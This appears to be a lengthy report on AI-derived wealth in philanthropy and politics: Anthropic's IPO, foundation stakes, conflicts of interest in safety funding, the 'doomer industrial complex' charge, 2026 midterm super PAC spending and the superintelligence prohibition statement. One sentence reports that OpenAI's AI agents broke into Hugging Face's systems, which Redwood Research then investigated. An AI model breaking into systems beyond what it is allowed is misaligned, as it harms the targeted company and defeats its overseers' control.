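Bloomberg's *Anthropic Becomes World's 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO* (2026) valued Anthropic at $1.8 trillion, or $97.17 a share, at the end of its first day of trading. The shares later closed below the $83 IPO price two days in a row. Eastmoney's *周五反弹扭转全周跌势 Anthropic单日涨11%收复发行价* (2026) reported that they rose 11% to $91.88 on 27 November. At that price, the company is worth about $1.7 trillion.

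The table uses the 27 November price for Anthropic and Olson's figure of $130 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. The last column shows the amounts if both companies lost 80% of their value.

| Source of money | Value now | 10% of that, paid out in a year | Value after an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, 26% of OpenAI | $130 billion | $13.0 billion | $26.0 billion |
| Anthropic's fund, 846.8 million shares | $78 billion | $7.8 billion | $15.6 billion |
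| Anthropic employees' pledges and the match, about 800 million shares | $74 billion | $7.4 billion | $14.8 billion |
| Founders' pledges, about 1.35 billion shares | $124 billion | $12.4 billion | $24.8 billion |
| Total | $406 billion | $40.6 billion | $81.2 billion |

Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so an extra $40.6 billion would raise the total by 6% to 7%. Although that is a small increase for American charity as a whole, it would be enormous for any field that received much of it. Berger compared $40 billion a year to five Gates Foundations.

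Much of the money is not available yet. Most Anthropic shareholders have to wait up to 180 days before selling, and the founders up to a year, though they may be able to sell some of their shares sooner. Almost a third of the total also depends on promises by the founders that nobody can enforce.

The best-known estimate of this money predates most of these figures. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, calculated in a May 2026 blog post that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. Her estimate depends on the companies keeping their value, people giving what they say they intend to, and donors spending about 10% of their charitable assets each year. Berger and the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich discussed her post at a public event in July, and Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* is an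 edited record of their conversation.

Berger thought all this reasonable as a rough guide, based on perhaps $400 billion in assets, but called the inputs "highly uncertain". Reich doubted that donors would give 10% a year. He said that even in earlier waves of new wealth, rich people had tended to give a flat 1% or 1.5% a year. If donors give 1.5%, the $406 billion would yield about $6 billion a year, which is 85% less than at 10% and a larger reduction than an 80% crash would cause.

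Reich blamed the financial industry for some of the slowness. Advisers encourage newly rich employees to use donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose charities later. The law sets no deadline for spending the money, and the firms that hold it earn fees while it stays there. Berger replied that these accounts seem to pay out an average of around 20% a year, well above the 5% that American law requires of private foundations. Reich accepted an average of 15% to 20% but pointed out that the industry doesn't publish figures for each account, so a few people emptying their accounts could conceal many who give nothing.

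Reich also thought the estimate might be too low, and mentioned $50 billion or even $100 billion a year as the upper end. To reach $100 billion, donors would need $1 trillion in charitable assets if they spent 10% a year, or would have to spend about a quarter of today's $406 billion every year. The faster spending could make sense if the donors believe their companies' predictions. Someone who expects AGI within ten years, and a world of plenty after it, has little reason to save money for the 2050s.

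### Coefficient Giving and the money for safety research

Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, much of it to global health and animal welfare. Berger said it was about one-tenth the size of the Gates Foundation last year, and he equated five Gates Foundations with $40 billion. That puts Coefficient Giving's grants for all causes at roughly $800 million last year, and its AI budget must be well below that. The $36 million it gave Redwood Research would be about 4.5% of a year's giving on that scale, which is a lot for one research group.

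Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning it will grow or shrink with the companies' share prices. Her example is Redwood, one of two organisations OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Her claim goes too far as a description of that investigation, because Redwood had its grant before Anthropic's shares were on the market, and the fortune behind Coefficient Giving came mainly from Facebook.

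It is more convincing as a forecast. Moskovitz and Tuna, whose money built Coefficient Giving, were early investors in Anthropic. Many of the new donors who might fund safety research will be Anthropic employees, and the OpenAI Foundation has its own programme on AI's risks. Expected share prices have already affected some grants for other causes. In July, Coefficient Giving raised to $1 billion its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends charities that help the world's poorest people. It did so partly because it anticipated "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Berger advises that people who already have money to give should spend it sooner, while there are still obvious gaps to fill.

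### Conflicts of interest

A charity that owns AI shares loses money if AI companies do badly. Suppose Anthropic's fund considered a $10 million grant to a campaign for slower AI development, and the campaign would lower Anthropic's share price by 1%. The fund's remaining shares would lose $778 million in value, so the grant would cost it $788 million in total. The fund's managers could still approve the grant without becoming personally poorer, but they would have that much less to spend on everything else.

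Anthropic's promise to enlarge the fund makes this stronger. For every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, the board may give the fund another 2% of the company. The baseline is reportedly the $83 sale price, so the first increase could come at $124.50 a share. The fund's original shares would then be worth $105 billion, up from $70 billion at $83, and an extra 2% of today's shares would bring the total to about $151 billion. A 50% rise in the share price could therefore more than double the fund. The arrangement gives the public a larger share of Anthropic's success, and it gives anyone who hopes for grants from the fund a larger interest in that success.

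The problem is sharper for the OpenAI Foundation because it can also choose the company's directors. If it concluded that OpenAI was moving dangerously fast, appointing a more cautious board would probably do more than any grant, but could also wipe out billions of dollars of the foundation's own wealth. A foundation devoted to its mission ought to accept that loss, though a critic could reasonably ask for evidence that the OpenAI Foundation would.

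A spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit last year so they would not profit personally. But the spokesperson did not name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't easily find out who controls the shares or whether the nonprofit has sold them.

### What a crash would do

A crash would be a danger even if every donor were impartial. The fund's shares fell from about $94 billion at the first trade on 19 November, at $111.50 a share, to about $70 billion at the close before the rebound, a loss equal to about three years of the Gates Foundation's spending. This harmed nobody, because the fund had not promised the money to anyone, but a charity that had hired staff based on the first figure would have been in trouble.

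The effect of a crash in AI shares on safety research would depend on what caused it. If investors lost interest because AI had stopped improving, researchers might have fewer new dangers to study and could manage with a smaller budget. If the shares fell because an AI system had caused a disaster, researchers would lose their funding just when governments most needed their help.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who directs the Wild Animal Initiative, a funder of research on wild animal welfare, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Many of them learned this when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business collapsed in 2022. But having ten donors instead of one does not make a charity much safer if all ten own Anthropic shares.

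Donors can reduce this danger by selling their shares as soon as the rules allow and moving the money into other assets, or by paying several years of a grant in cash at the start. Selling would also remove most of the conflict of interest, but it would do much less to ease a grantee's fear of offending the donor, who may still be proud of the company.

### Whether grantees will criticise

A charity may avoid criticising AI companies because it hopes for another grant, even if nobody has asked it to keep quiet. Such self-censorship is harder to detect than a conflict of interest or a fall in share prices, because unpublished criticism usually leaves no record.

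The People-First AI Fund makes unrestricted grants and lets recipients choose their own tools, so a newspaper could, in principle, spend OpenAI Foundation money on investigating OpenAI. But the foundation decides who gets the next round of grants, and few of the 2026 recipients had received money before. A local newsroom with a $307,000 grant and no certainty of another has a reason to put off investigating OpenAI.

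Redwood is a more complicated case because it examined OpenAI with money from a funder whose main donors had invested in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's chief competitors. A better test of Redwood's independence would be how it treated a comparable failure at Anthropic.

Asterisk, which gets funding from Coefficient Giving, provides a small piece of evidence on each side. The magazine disclosed the grant and gave Reich, a well-known critic of large foundations, a lot of space to argue with Coefficient Giving's chief executive. But Reich, who was on GiveWell's board when what is now Coefficient Giving split off from it, also advised new donors to give Coefficient Giving their money. He had a respectable reason, because he thinks rich people in Silicon Valley want to be effective, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid hiring many staff, but can usually manage only two of the three unless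 they give through an organisation that already has the staff.

Researchers could use the People-First grants to test whether funding discourages criticism of the funder. They would compare how often the 163 recipients and a similar group of rejected applicants criticised OpenAI in the two years before the awards and the two years after. If the recipients criticised OpenAI less often after the awards and the rejected applicants didn't, the grants would be the likely cause.

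### Reich's objection and Berger's reply

Reich's main objection would apply even if AI shares never fell and grantees spoke freely. He describes large-scale philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence", and thinks such power deserves scrutiny in a democracy, not gratitude. His example is Bill Gates, who watched a documentary about a foreign social studies curriculum while on a treadmill and decided to try it in American schools. Reich said he also has ideas about education when he exercises, but not the money to act on them.

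The public helps pay for this influence. A donor who gives away shares that have risen in value owes no tax on the gain and can deduct the gift from taxable income. An early Anthropic employee's shares may have cost almost nothing, so nearly all their value is untaxed gain. Berger thinks these rules are a bigger problem than donor-advised funds because they favour the rich so heavily. Reich asks why donors should get tax subsidies and be allowed to run foundations forever with little accountability, merely to express their view of the good.

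He answers that philanthropy is justified when it pays for experiments that are too slow or risky for governments and markets. He thinks donors should gather evidence on what works and then ask the public, usually through a legislature, to take over the successes. He complained that Ransohoff's essay has roles for donors, organisations that distribute their money and people who start nonprofits, but none for government, which spends far more than all of them.

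Berger starts from the individual. He sees a billionaire's gift as broadly similar in kind to an ordinary person's donation, and thinks Reich leaves too little room for people to pursue their own idea of a good world. His best argument is that even well-functioning democracies neglect some people. Children who would benefit from a malaria vaccine can't vote in American elections, and their families have too little money to interest drug companies. People who would move to a city if it built more housing can't vote there yet. Berger's foundation funds work on both issues.

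Reich concedes much of this for poor countries, where he calls philanthropy "a worthy Band-Aid", a second-best substitute for politics. He does not think it can replace a working government.

AI safety is a difficult case for both Berger and Reich. Berger's argument seems to cover it well, because people in other countries and future generations would suffer from an AI catastrophe but have no vote on how American companies behave. But many safety grants are meant to change public policy, and Reich said that philanthropists are most at risk of becoming a "plutocratic force" when they try to do that. A grant for research on detecting deception in AI models fits his idea of an experiment that the public can later adopt. Paying the salaries of AI advisers in Congress, as Coefficient Giving did in 2023, is closer to what worries him. The same test would apply to the Ford Foundation's support for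 congressional fellows, and to a union-friendly foundation that paid for experts on workplace surveillance.

### How nonprofits are responding

Some nonprofits are preparing to grow. GiveDirectly, which sends money to poor households through their mobile phones, has spent months looking for obstacles that might prevent it from expanding quickly. One is that recipients need phones. GiveDirectly offers them for about $15, usually deducted from the first payment, and this year it secured investment for a supply chain that could provide many more. Its president, Nick Allardice, described his mood as "cautious optimism".

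Such preparations matter because money can arrive faster than people can use it well. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". A charity that gives out cash can spend a large sum by paying more households, but a team of AI safety researchers may need years to train new members. Suddenly doubling the team's budget might mostly raise salaries.

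Other groups, including Omidyar Network and the signatories of the letter *Not For Private Gain*, contested OpenAI's restructuring because it would decide who controlled the money and the company behind it. The foundation kept its power to appoint the company's board, which was much of what the signatories wanted, though we can't tell how much they influenced the outcome.

The letter signatories' campaign and GiveDirectly's phones reflect different ideas of what the OpenAI Foundation is for. A charity that hopes for grants will want the foundation's stake in the company to be as valuable as possible. The signatories cared more about whether the foundation could overrule the company, which would matter even if the stake were worth nothing.

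### One donor in both camps

The OpenAI Foundation says on its website that it "is built to address both" AI's "extraordinary potential" and the need to prepare for the challenges of advanced AI. Its income depends on a company that is trying to build AGI as soon as it safely can. The foundation could fund both an AI-designed drug and a test for dangerous models, but someone who thought of it as accelerationist would expect only the drug.

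Donations from Anthropic and its founders are just as hard to predict from their camp in the AI debate. In November the company committed $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits, separately from its Public Benefit Fund. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, the anti-poverty charity GLIDE and a toy programme run by San Francisco's firefighters. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at least one of Anthropic's founders would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for children.

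Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have ties to effective altruism, and knowing this is more helpful than the "accelerate versus existential dread" framing. These ties suggest that global health, animal welfare and AI safety will receive substantial donations, as many observers expect. Only AI safety has to do with fear of AI, so a malaria charity that assumed Anthropic's employees cared only about extinction might not apply for funding.

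## The "doomer industrial complex" charge and the 2026 elections

Opponents of regulation can point to the concentration of money behind AI safety research and argue that if a few rich people pay for most of the work on extinction risk, perhaps they also paid for the public's distrust of AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then advising President Trump on AI, made that accusation in a November 2025 post on X about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". With this charge, a politician can use the two-camp framing to dismiss anyone who wants limits on AI as a hired member of the other camp.

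### A billion dollars of distrust

In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Fortune's Eva Roytburg (2025) reported that Sacks blamed public dislike of AI on a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires, including Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried. His main evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

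China and the United States differ in many ways besides their number of effective altruists, so the gap between them would be stronger evidence if it had grown as the donors spent more. It hardly grew. The pollster Ipsos asked a similar question in 2022, before ChatGPT came out and before most of the publicity about extinction, and got 78% in China and 35% in the United States. By that measure, Americans' opinion of AI improved slightly during the years when propaganda was allegedly turning them against it.

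The donors also spent most of their money on elite institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that for a decade they spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading these institutions to take existential risk seriously, which produced a supply of staff for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Safety groups turned to popular online video only recently.

Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has spent years mapping the organisations concerned with AI extinction risk and their funders. But her newsletter, according to Reletter's *AI PANIC*, describes stories about human extinction as having "failed to resonate" with the public. Trippenbach and colleagues found much the same when they tested campaign messages. If the stories failed, they can't be why Americans distrust AI. The money may still have influenced legislators,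 as critics of the congressional fellowships feared in 2023, but that is a different and more plausible accusation.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, replied that AI has "enormous potential" as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work on both. This answered the suggestion that it hates technology, but not the question of its influence. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a popular newsletter on effective altruism, replied more directly, telling Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. He added that a risk does not become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it. That is true, but wealth can help explain why legislators hear about one serious risk more often than another.

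Weiss-Blatt calls the network top-down rather than grassroots, while Adelstein calls it fragmented. Both descriptions may be accurate. Weiss-Blatt's map shows hundreds of separate organisations, but one very large donor can affect what they do without anyone coordinating them, because researchers who know what the biggest funder likes will tend to propose it.

People outside Trump's circle of allies are also suspicious of the warnings. *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* appeared on Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning site whose founder, Josh Marshall, finds it bizarre that the industry calls AI both essential and quite likely to exterminate us. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI companies of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Sacks thinks the warnings hurt the industry, whereas Ahmed thinks they help its leaders.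 They might each be right about different companies, in which case the industry is not a single side in a two-sided debate.

### What Weiss-Blatt's totals count

Weiss-Blatt's figure has grown quickly, partly because donors gave more and partly because she counted more kinds of money. Techdirt's *2023* gives her first widely read total, half a billion dollars from effective altruist organisations since 2014, most of it from Open Philanthropy. The total left out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and the labour market. That was sensible for a map of extinction funding, but it means that even by her account the money did not fund work on the concerns that Adelstein thinks most people have.

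A later summary put the total at $883 million. Weiss-Blatt then wrote on X, in a post saved in *Test Information Space*, that neither figure included the Future of Life Institute's $665 million, and that the true totals were closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The $665 million was the value of a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency to the institute from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum. The earlier totals mostly measured grants that donors had paid out, while the institute could keep the money it received for years. Adding the two gives a rough idea of the field's resources, but not of what anyone has spent on changing minds.

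Her October 2026 total is $2.879 billion. It adds together past grants, transfers between organisations, grants that advisers recommended, and projections of future giving. Such a total can exceed the amount donors have given. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a fund, which passes $8 million of it to a laboratory. An adviser who suggested the laboratory lists the same $8 million among its recommendations, and observers expect the donor to give another $12 million next year. The four entries add up to $38 million, but the donor has given only $10 million.

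Overlaps like this occur among AI safety funders. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants in 2026. Recommendations are also a large part of the field, because some of its biggest names advise others on where to give. How much this inflates the $2.879 billion depends on how many entries describe the same dollars. Tracing the largest entries from donor to final recipient would help readers check the figure before using it.

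Projections affect the total even more. Coefficient Giving's public grants for AI safety came to about $400 million in 2025 and might reach around $1 billion in 2026. A total that includes the 2026 projection will be hundreds of millions of dollars higher than one that counts only grants already made.

Weiss-Blatt attributes $2.034 billion of her total, or 71%, to Coefficient Giving and the remaining $845 million to all other donors combined. She leaves out a further $868 million, more than she attributes to those other donors. Choices about what to include could therefore change which donors appear important, though probably not the finding that Coefficient Giving is the largest.

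That finding is the part of the map a foundation can use, because it shows that the field depends heavily on one funder, as people inside it readily admit. It can't show that the recipients share a plan, and much of the money did not pay for publicity. Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy also funded technical research on how to make AI systems behave as intended, including at OpenAI and Anthropic. The total therefore overstates any propaganda budget, since it includes the salaries of engineers at the companies the propaganda supposedly attacks.

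### Who may regulate AI

The industry's own political money has a narrower purpose. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main industry-backed groups aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. The groups want Congress to pass a single federal law that overrides state rules.

There is a reasonable case for preempting state AI laws, since a start-up can't easily follow fifty sets of rules. But Congress had passed no general AI law, so preemption in 2025 would have removed the existing rules and replaced them with very little. That spring, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

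The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the ban's chief supporter in the Senate, voted to drop it once it was certain to lose. Still, its opponents were varied. The Republican senator Marsha Blackburn led the effort to remove it, partly because her state, Tennessee, had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Republican governors, including the governor of Arkansas, didn't want Washington to override their states' laws, and a billion dollars from effective altruists is not needed to explain that. The ban would have covered rules on deepfakes, hiring software and children's chatbots as well as rules on catastrophic risk, so groups that work on present harms and groups that fear extinction had the same reason to lobby against it.

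Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the industry still needed votes in Congress. California and New York had meanwhile passed safety laws for the largest AI developers. The New York law's sponsor, state legislator Alex Bores, was running for Congress.

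### Super PACs on both sides

Leading the Future, the biggest industry-backed network, launched in August 2025. It is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Andreessen was funding the position he had argued for in his manifesto, so the framing describes this network quite well. Other groups on the industry's side included Innovation Council Action and Alliance for a Better Future, which supports Republicans.

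*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. Such a group builds up a large fund and spends from it against a few opponents, in either party, so that other politicians hesitate to oppose it. If the threat works, the group can leave most of the money unspent.

Public First, a network formed to oppose Leading the Future, started a few months later. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave much more to Public First Action, the associated nonprofit, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. This restricts the nonprofit only partly, because using the gift for issue advertising would free up other money in its budget.

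The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million, or 42%, went to supporting or opposing Bores in the race for one Manhattan seat. Their spending then fell, and Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance specialists thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, said the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centres and AI systems "that no one asked for".

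*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) presented the contest as a fight between competing visions within the AI industry. That was accurate for the primaries, when a company that wanted tighter rules financed one side and executives who wanted looser rules financed the other. But Gage counts six factions in AI politics, and three of them spent substantial sums on the elections. The third of these spenders, which she calls AI Populists, includes teachers' unions, Democratic donors and some technology workers. They think the problem is who controls AI, and they aim to make AI money a liability for any politician who takes it.

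The safety and populist groups together outspent the industry's groups on federal races, according to Gage's figures, which come from a tracker run by the news site Transformer. By 6 November, the industry's groups had spent $27.9 million directly on those races, while the safety and populist groups had spent $44.4 million. Leading the Future, an industry group, finished with more than $20 million unspent. These campaign totals are not comparable with Weiss-Blatt's billions, because American charities may not pay for election campaigns, and most of the money on her map came from charitable funders.

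### The results

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. The table shows how the three main groups of spenders did in the general election.

| Spenders | Where the money came from | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Lost a Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina; won a House race in Florida and several safe seats |
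| Public First | Amodei, Anthropic researchers | Four Democrats won; four Republicans lost and one won |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Teachers' unions, Democratic donors, technology workers | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Transformer's assessment was that the industry's groups fell flat while the safety groups "won big" (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Public First agreed, calling the outcome "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation (quoted in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The first half of Transformer's assessment, about the industry's groups, is fair. In South Carolina, the industry's network spent $3.2 million by official records, or $4.8 million by press reports, on the Republican Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline", beat her.

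The second half is too generous to Public First. Thirteen candidates in the table were backed by a named network and were not industry-backed candidates in safe seats. Predicting that the safety-backed candidates would win and the industry-backed ones would lose gives the right result for eight of them. Predicting by party alone, with every Democrat winning and every Republican losing, gives the right result for twelve, missing only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. In Florida's 25th district, the networks backed opposing candidates, and the industry's candidate won, presumably because he was the Democrat.

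The populists' perfect record needs the same caution, as Gage herself notes. Nearly all their targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The groups' claim of 11 victories out of 11 also counts Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, once for each group. Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat who lost in Los Angeles, is the most interesting case because a national swing to the Democrats can't explain his defeat.

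It is less clear whether voters cared about AI than whether the money worked. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But people can call many things a major factor, and the question did not separate concern about AI from concern about a data centre nearby. Hashim judges that AI did not decide many votes outside local races and ballot measures.

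Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres across ten states, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term halts to construction could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. If so, the election's biggest effect on the speed of AI development came from people voting about land, water and electricity bills. Populists in both parties support these measures, and the donors on Weiss-Blatt's map and Leading the Future had little involvement in them.

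Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law on the most advanced AI in early 2027. It would go further than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, by requiring tests and government approval of the most powerful models, and it would override fewer state laws. Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats, in which case they would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills require. They would also need Trump's signature. Hashim thinks the defeat may have made Trump doubt the advisers who steered him towards the industry, but admits that "with Trump, nothing is certain".

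Both campaigns say they will return in future elections, and Leading the Future is talking about 2028. A legislator who won by a thousand votes could still fear a fund with $20 million left.

### Paying for attention

Election spending is public, at least in outline, but money that pays people to talk about AI is often harder to see. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, sponsored an episode of the popular YouTube programme SciShow that got 1.8 million views, though viewers of a sponsored episode can at least find out who sponsored it. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public".

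Supporters of the industry have used similar methods, perhaps less openly. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, published on the site Model Republic, Johnston (2026) found suspicious similarities among posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act. The bill would stop companies from selling advanced AI chips to China. Johnston thought the posts hinted at a coordinated effort and asked whether someone had paid for them. Similar wording doesn't prove payment, since influencers also copy each other without being paid. But similarities in what people wrote and when are better evidence of coordination than a list of groups that share a donor, because the donor may not know what a grantee is about to publish.

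Funding for journalism raises a subtler problem. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, will pay newsrooms and independent reporters $10 million by the end of 2027. Few newspapers can afford a full-time AI correspondent, so the grants will probably produce reporting that would not otherwise exist. Even if nobody interferes with the articles, the grants could also make coverage of catastrophe more common than coverage of, say, benefits software, because an editor with one free reporter will often choose the kind of story that comes with funding.

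The Tarbell Center also publishes Transformer, the source of both Hashim's assessment and the spending tracker that Gage used. This connection is relevant to Transformer's claim that safety groups won big. The tracker is less of a concern because it reproduces official filings that anyone can check. Hashim also said that AI had decided few votes, which did not flatter his publisher's allies.

A foundation that fears this kind of imbalance could pay for reporting on subjects the Tarbell Center is likely to neglect. For $1 million a year, it could perhaps support eight or ten local reporters covering AI in schools, courts and workplaces. It would then be in a better position than Sacks to show that it wanted people to hear the other side.

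### What the charge costs other groups

The accusation does the most harm to organisations that have nothing to do with effective altruism. Suppose a residents' association in Ohio opposes a data centre because of electricity bills. If a county commissioner suspects that a Silicon Valley billionaire funds the association, it may spend its five minutes at the hearing explaining where its money comes from, even though its opponents never had to prove the connection.

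Neutral labels can have a milder version of the same effect. Transformer's tracker divides campaign groups into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". That puts Guardrails Alliance, which has money from the American Federation of Teachers and a professors' association, on the same side as a network funded by Anthropic's staff. The label is accurate if "safety" means any restriction on AI, but a union member could reasonably be surprised that her dues were counted towards a campaign about catastrophic risk. A funder relying on the label might also assume that Coefficient Giving had already funded both groups.

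The best-documented harm so far involves a different suspected funder, Elon Musk. In October 2025 OpenAI defended sending subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to several nonprofits that had opposed its restructuring. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, found it suspicious that so many had raised objections after Musk sued the company. One of them, Encode, had filed a brief in support of Musk's case, so OpenAI had some reason to ask about it. Others had only criticised the restructuring in public. A subpoena is a trivial expense for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a charity with five staff may have to stop work and find a lawyer.

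A less visible harm is that groups may avoid each other. An AI ethics organisation that spends its time proving it takes no effective altruist money has a reason to refuse a joint letter with a group that does take it, even if they agree about the bill. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. The fight over preemption suggests that a broad enough threat can bring such groups together, but most bills are narrower than a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws.

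Organisations can protect themselves with fairly little effort by publishing a list of their main funders and how much each gave. This won't satisfy someone who has already decided that they are part of a plot, but it lets a busy legislator or journalist check the charge quickly, and the accuser then has to name a grant.

### When it is fair to ask who pays

Funding deserves scrutiny when an organisation's usefulness depends on its independence. An evaluator's customers, for example, rely on it to report results that some of its supporters might not like. Scrutiny matters less for PauseAI, whose view of AI companies is clear without examining its finances.

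*Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives a good example in SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic and attends its board as an observer. An Anthropic researcher also advises on SaferAI projects, including the rating method. SaferAI has no published policy on conflicts of interest. It has lowered ratings three times, which suggests that it is not simply favouring companies it has ties to. But as the article points out, medicine would require an institute with the same ties to a drug company to disclose them, whether or not its verdicts were favourable, and no regulator requires this in AI safety.

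The writer Kevin Bass (2026) makes a much larger claim, that METR, a nonprofit that tests how capable and dangerous AI models are, can't assess Anthropic impartially because METR's funders depend on Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He says Good Ventures holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. These funders also support the Tarbell Center, so in his view the same money pays both for fear of AI and for the people who offer to inspect it. He argues that the warnings get louder as Anthropic grows, regardless of the facts.

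If Bass's figures are right, METR and its funders have a conflict of interest that they should disclose in detail. But this doesn't put the evaluator "on Anthropic's payroll", as he claims, because a foundation that owns shares in a company is separate from it and can sell them. Bass's loop also assumes that fear of AI makes Anthropic more valuable, yet the safety groups in question campaign for rules that would delay its products and expose it to penalties. Some regulation might help Anthropic by hurting smaller rivals, as Ahmed suspects, but a pause or a ban would not. Bass would need to show that METR tested Anthropic's models more leniently than other companies' models, and anyone can look for evidence of this because METR publishes many of its results.

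The same questions apply to companies that give staff instead of cash. Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside nonprofits, according to The Next Web. A food bank can probably accept a fellow without much worry. But a charity that lobbies on AI, or a newsroom that covers Anthropic, would have a colleague paid by the subject of its work. Critics objected to the congressional fellowships of 2023 for the same reason.

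Sacks's own interests deserve the same attention. He has money and friends in venture capital, the industry that financed Leading the Future. His firm did not answer Fortune's request for comment.

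## Calls to slow AI down in 2025 and 2026, and who joined them

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Silicon Valley ignored the request (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”*, 2025). By the end of November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both proposed limits on the technology they sell, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for the means to slow the whole field down. This episode supports the two-camp framing better than any other, because companies, politicians and charities were openly arguing about how fast AI should develop. But the people calling for a slowdown wanted to stop quite different things.

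### A prohibition with two conditions

The institute tried again in October 2025 with a one-sentence statement. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

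Several signatories stressed how much AI development they would still allow. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wants people to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools" that cure diseases. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only requires adequate safety measures. Russell is partly right, since few people would call the rules for approving medicines a ban. But a regulator can test a medicine on a few hundred patients before deciding whether to approve it. Scientists have no equivalent trial to settle their disagreements about superintelligence, so the prohibition could last for decades.

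The sentence also leaves the hardest practical questions open. Nobody can be sure how capable a model will be before training it, so a government would have to forbid some training runs that might be harmless. The signatories don't say which government would do this, or how anyone would establish that the public had agreed.

In a poll the institute published alongside the statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which goes too far because the 95% includes anyone who wants light regulation or has no opinion. The 64% is the better figure, though it comes from a campaign's own poll.

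### Bannon, Rice and the Pope's adviser

More than 15,000 people had signed by the end of the first day, according to a post that the Future of Life Institute reprinted. The AI Safety Newsletter later counted over 50,000 and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

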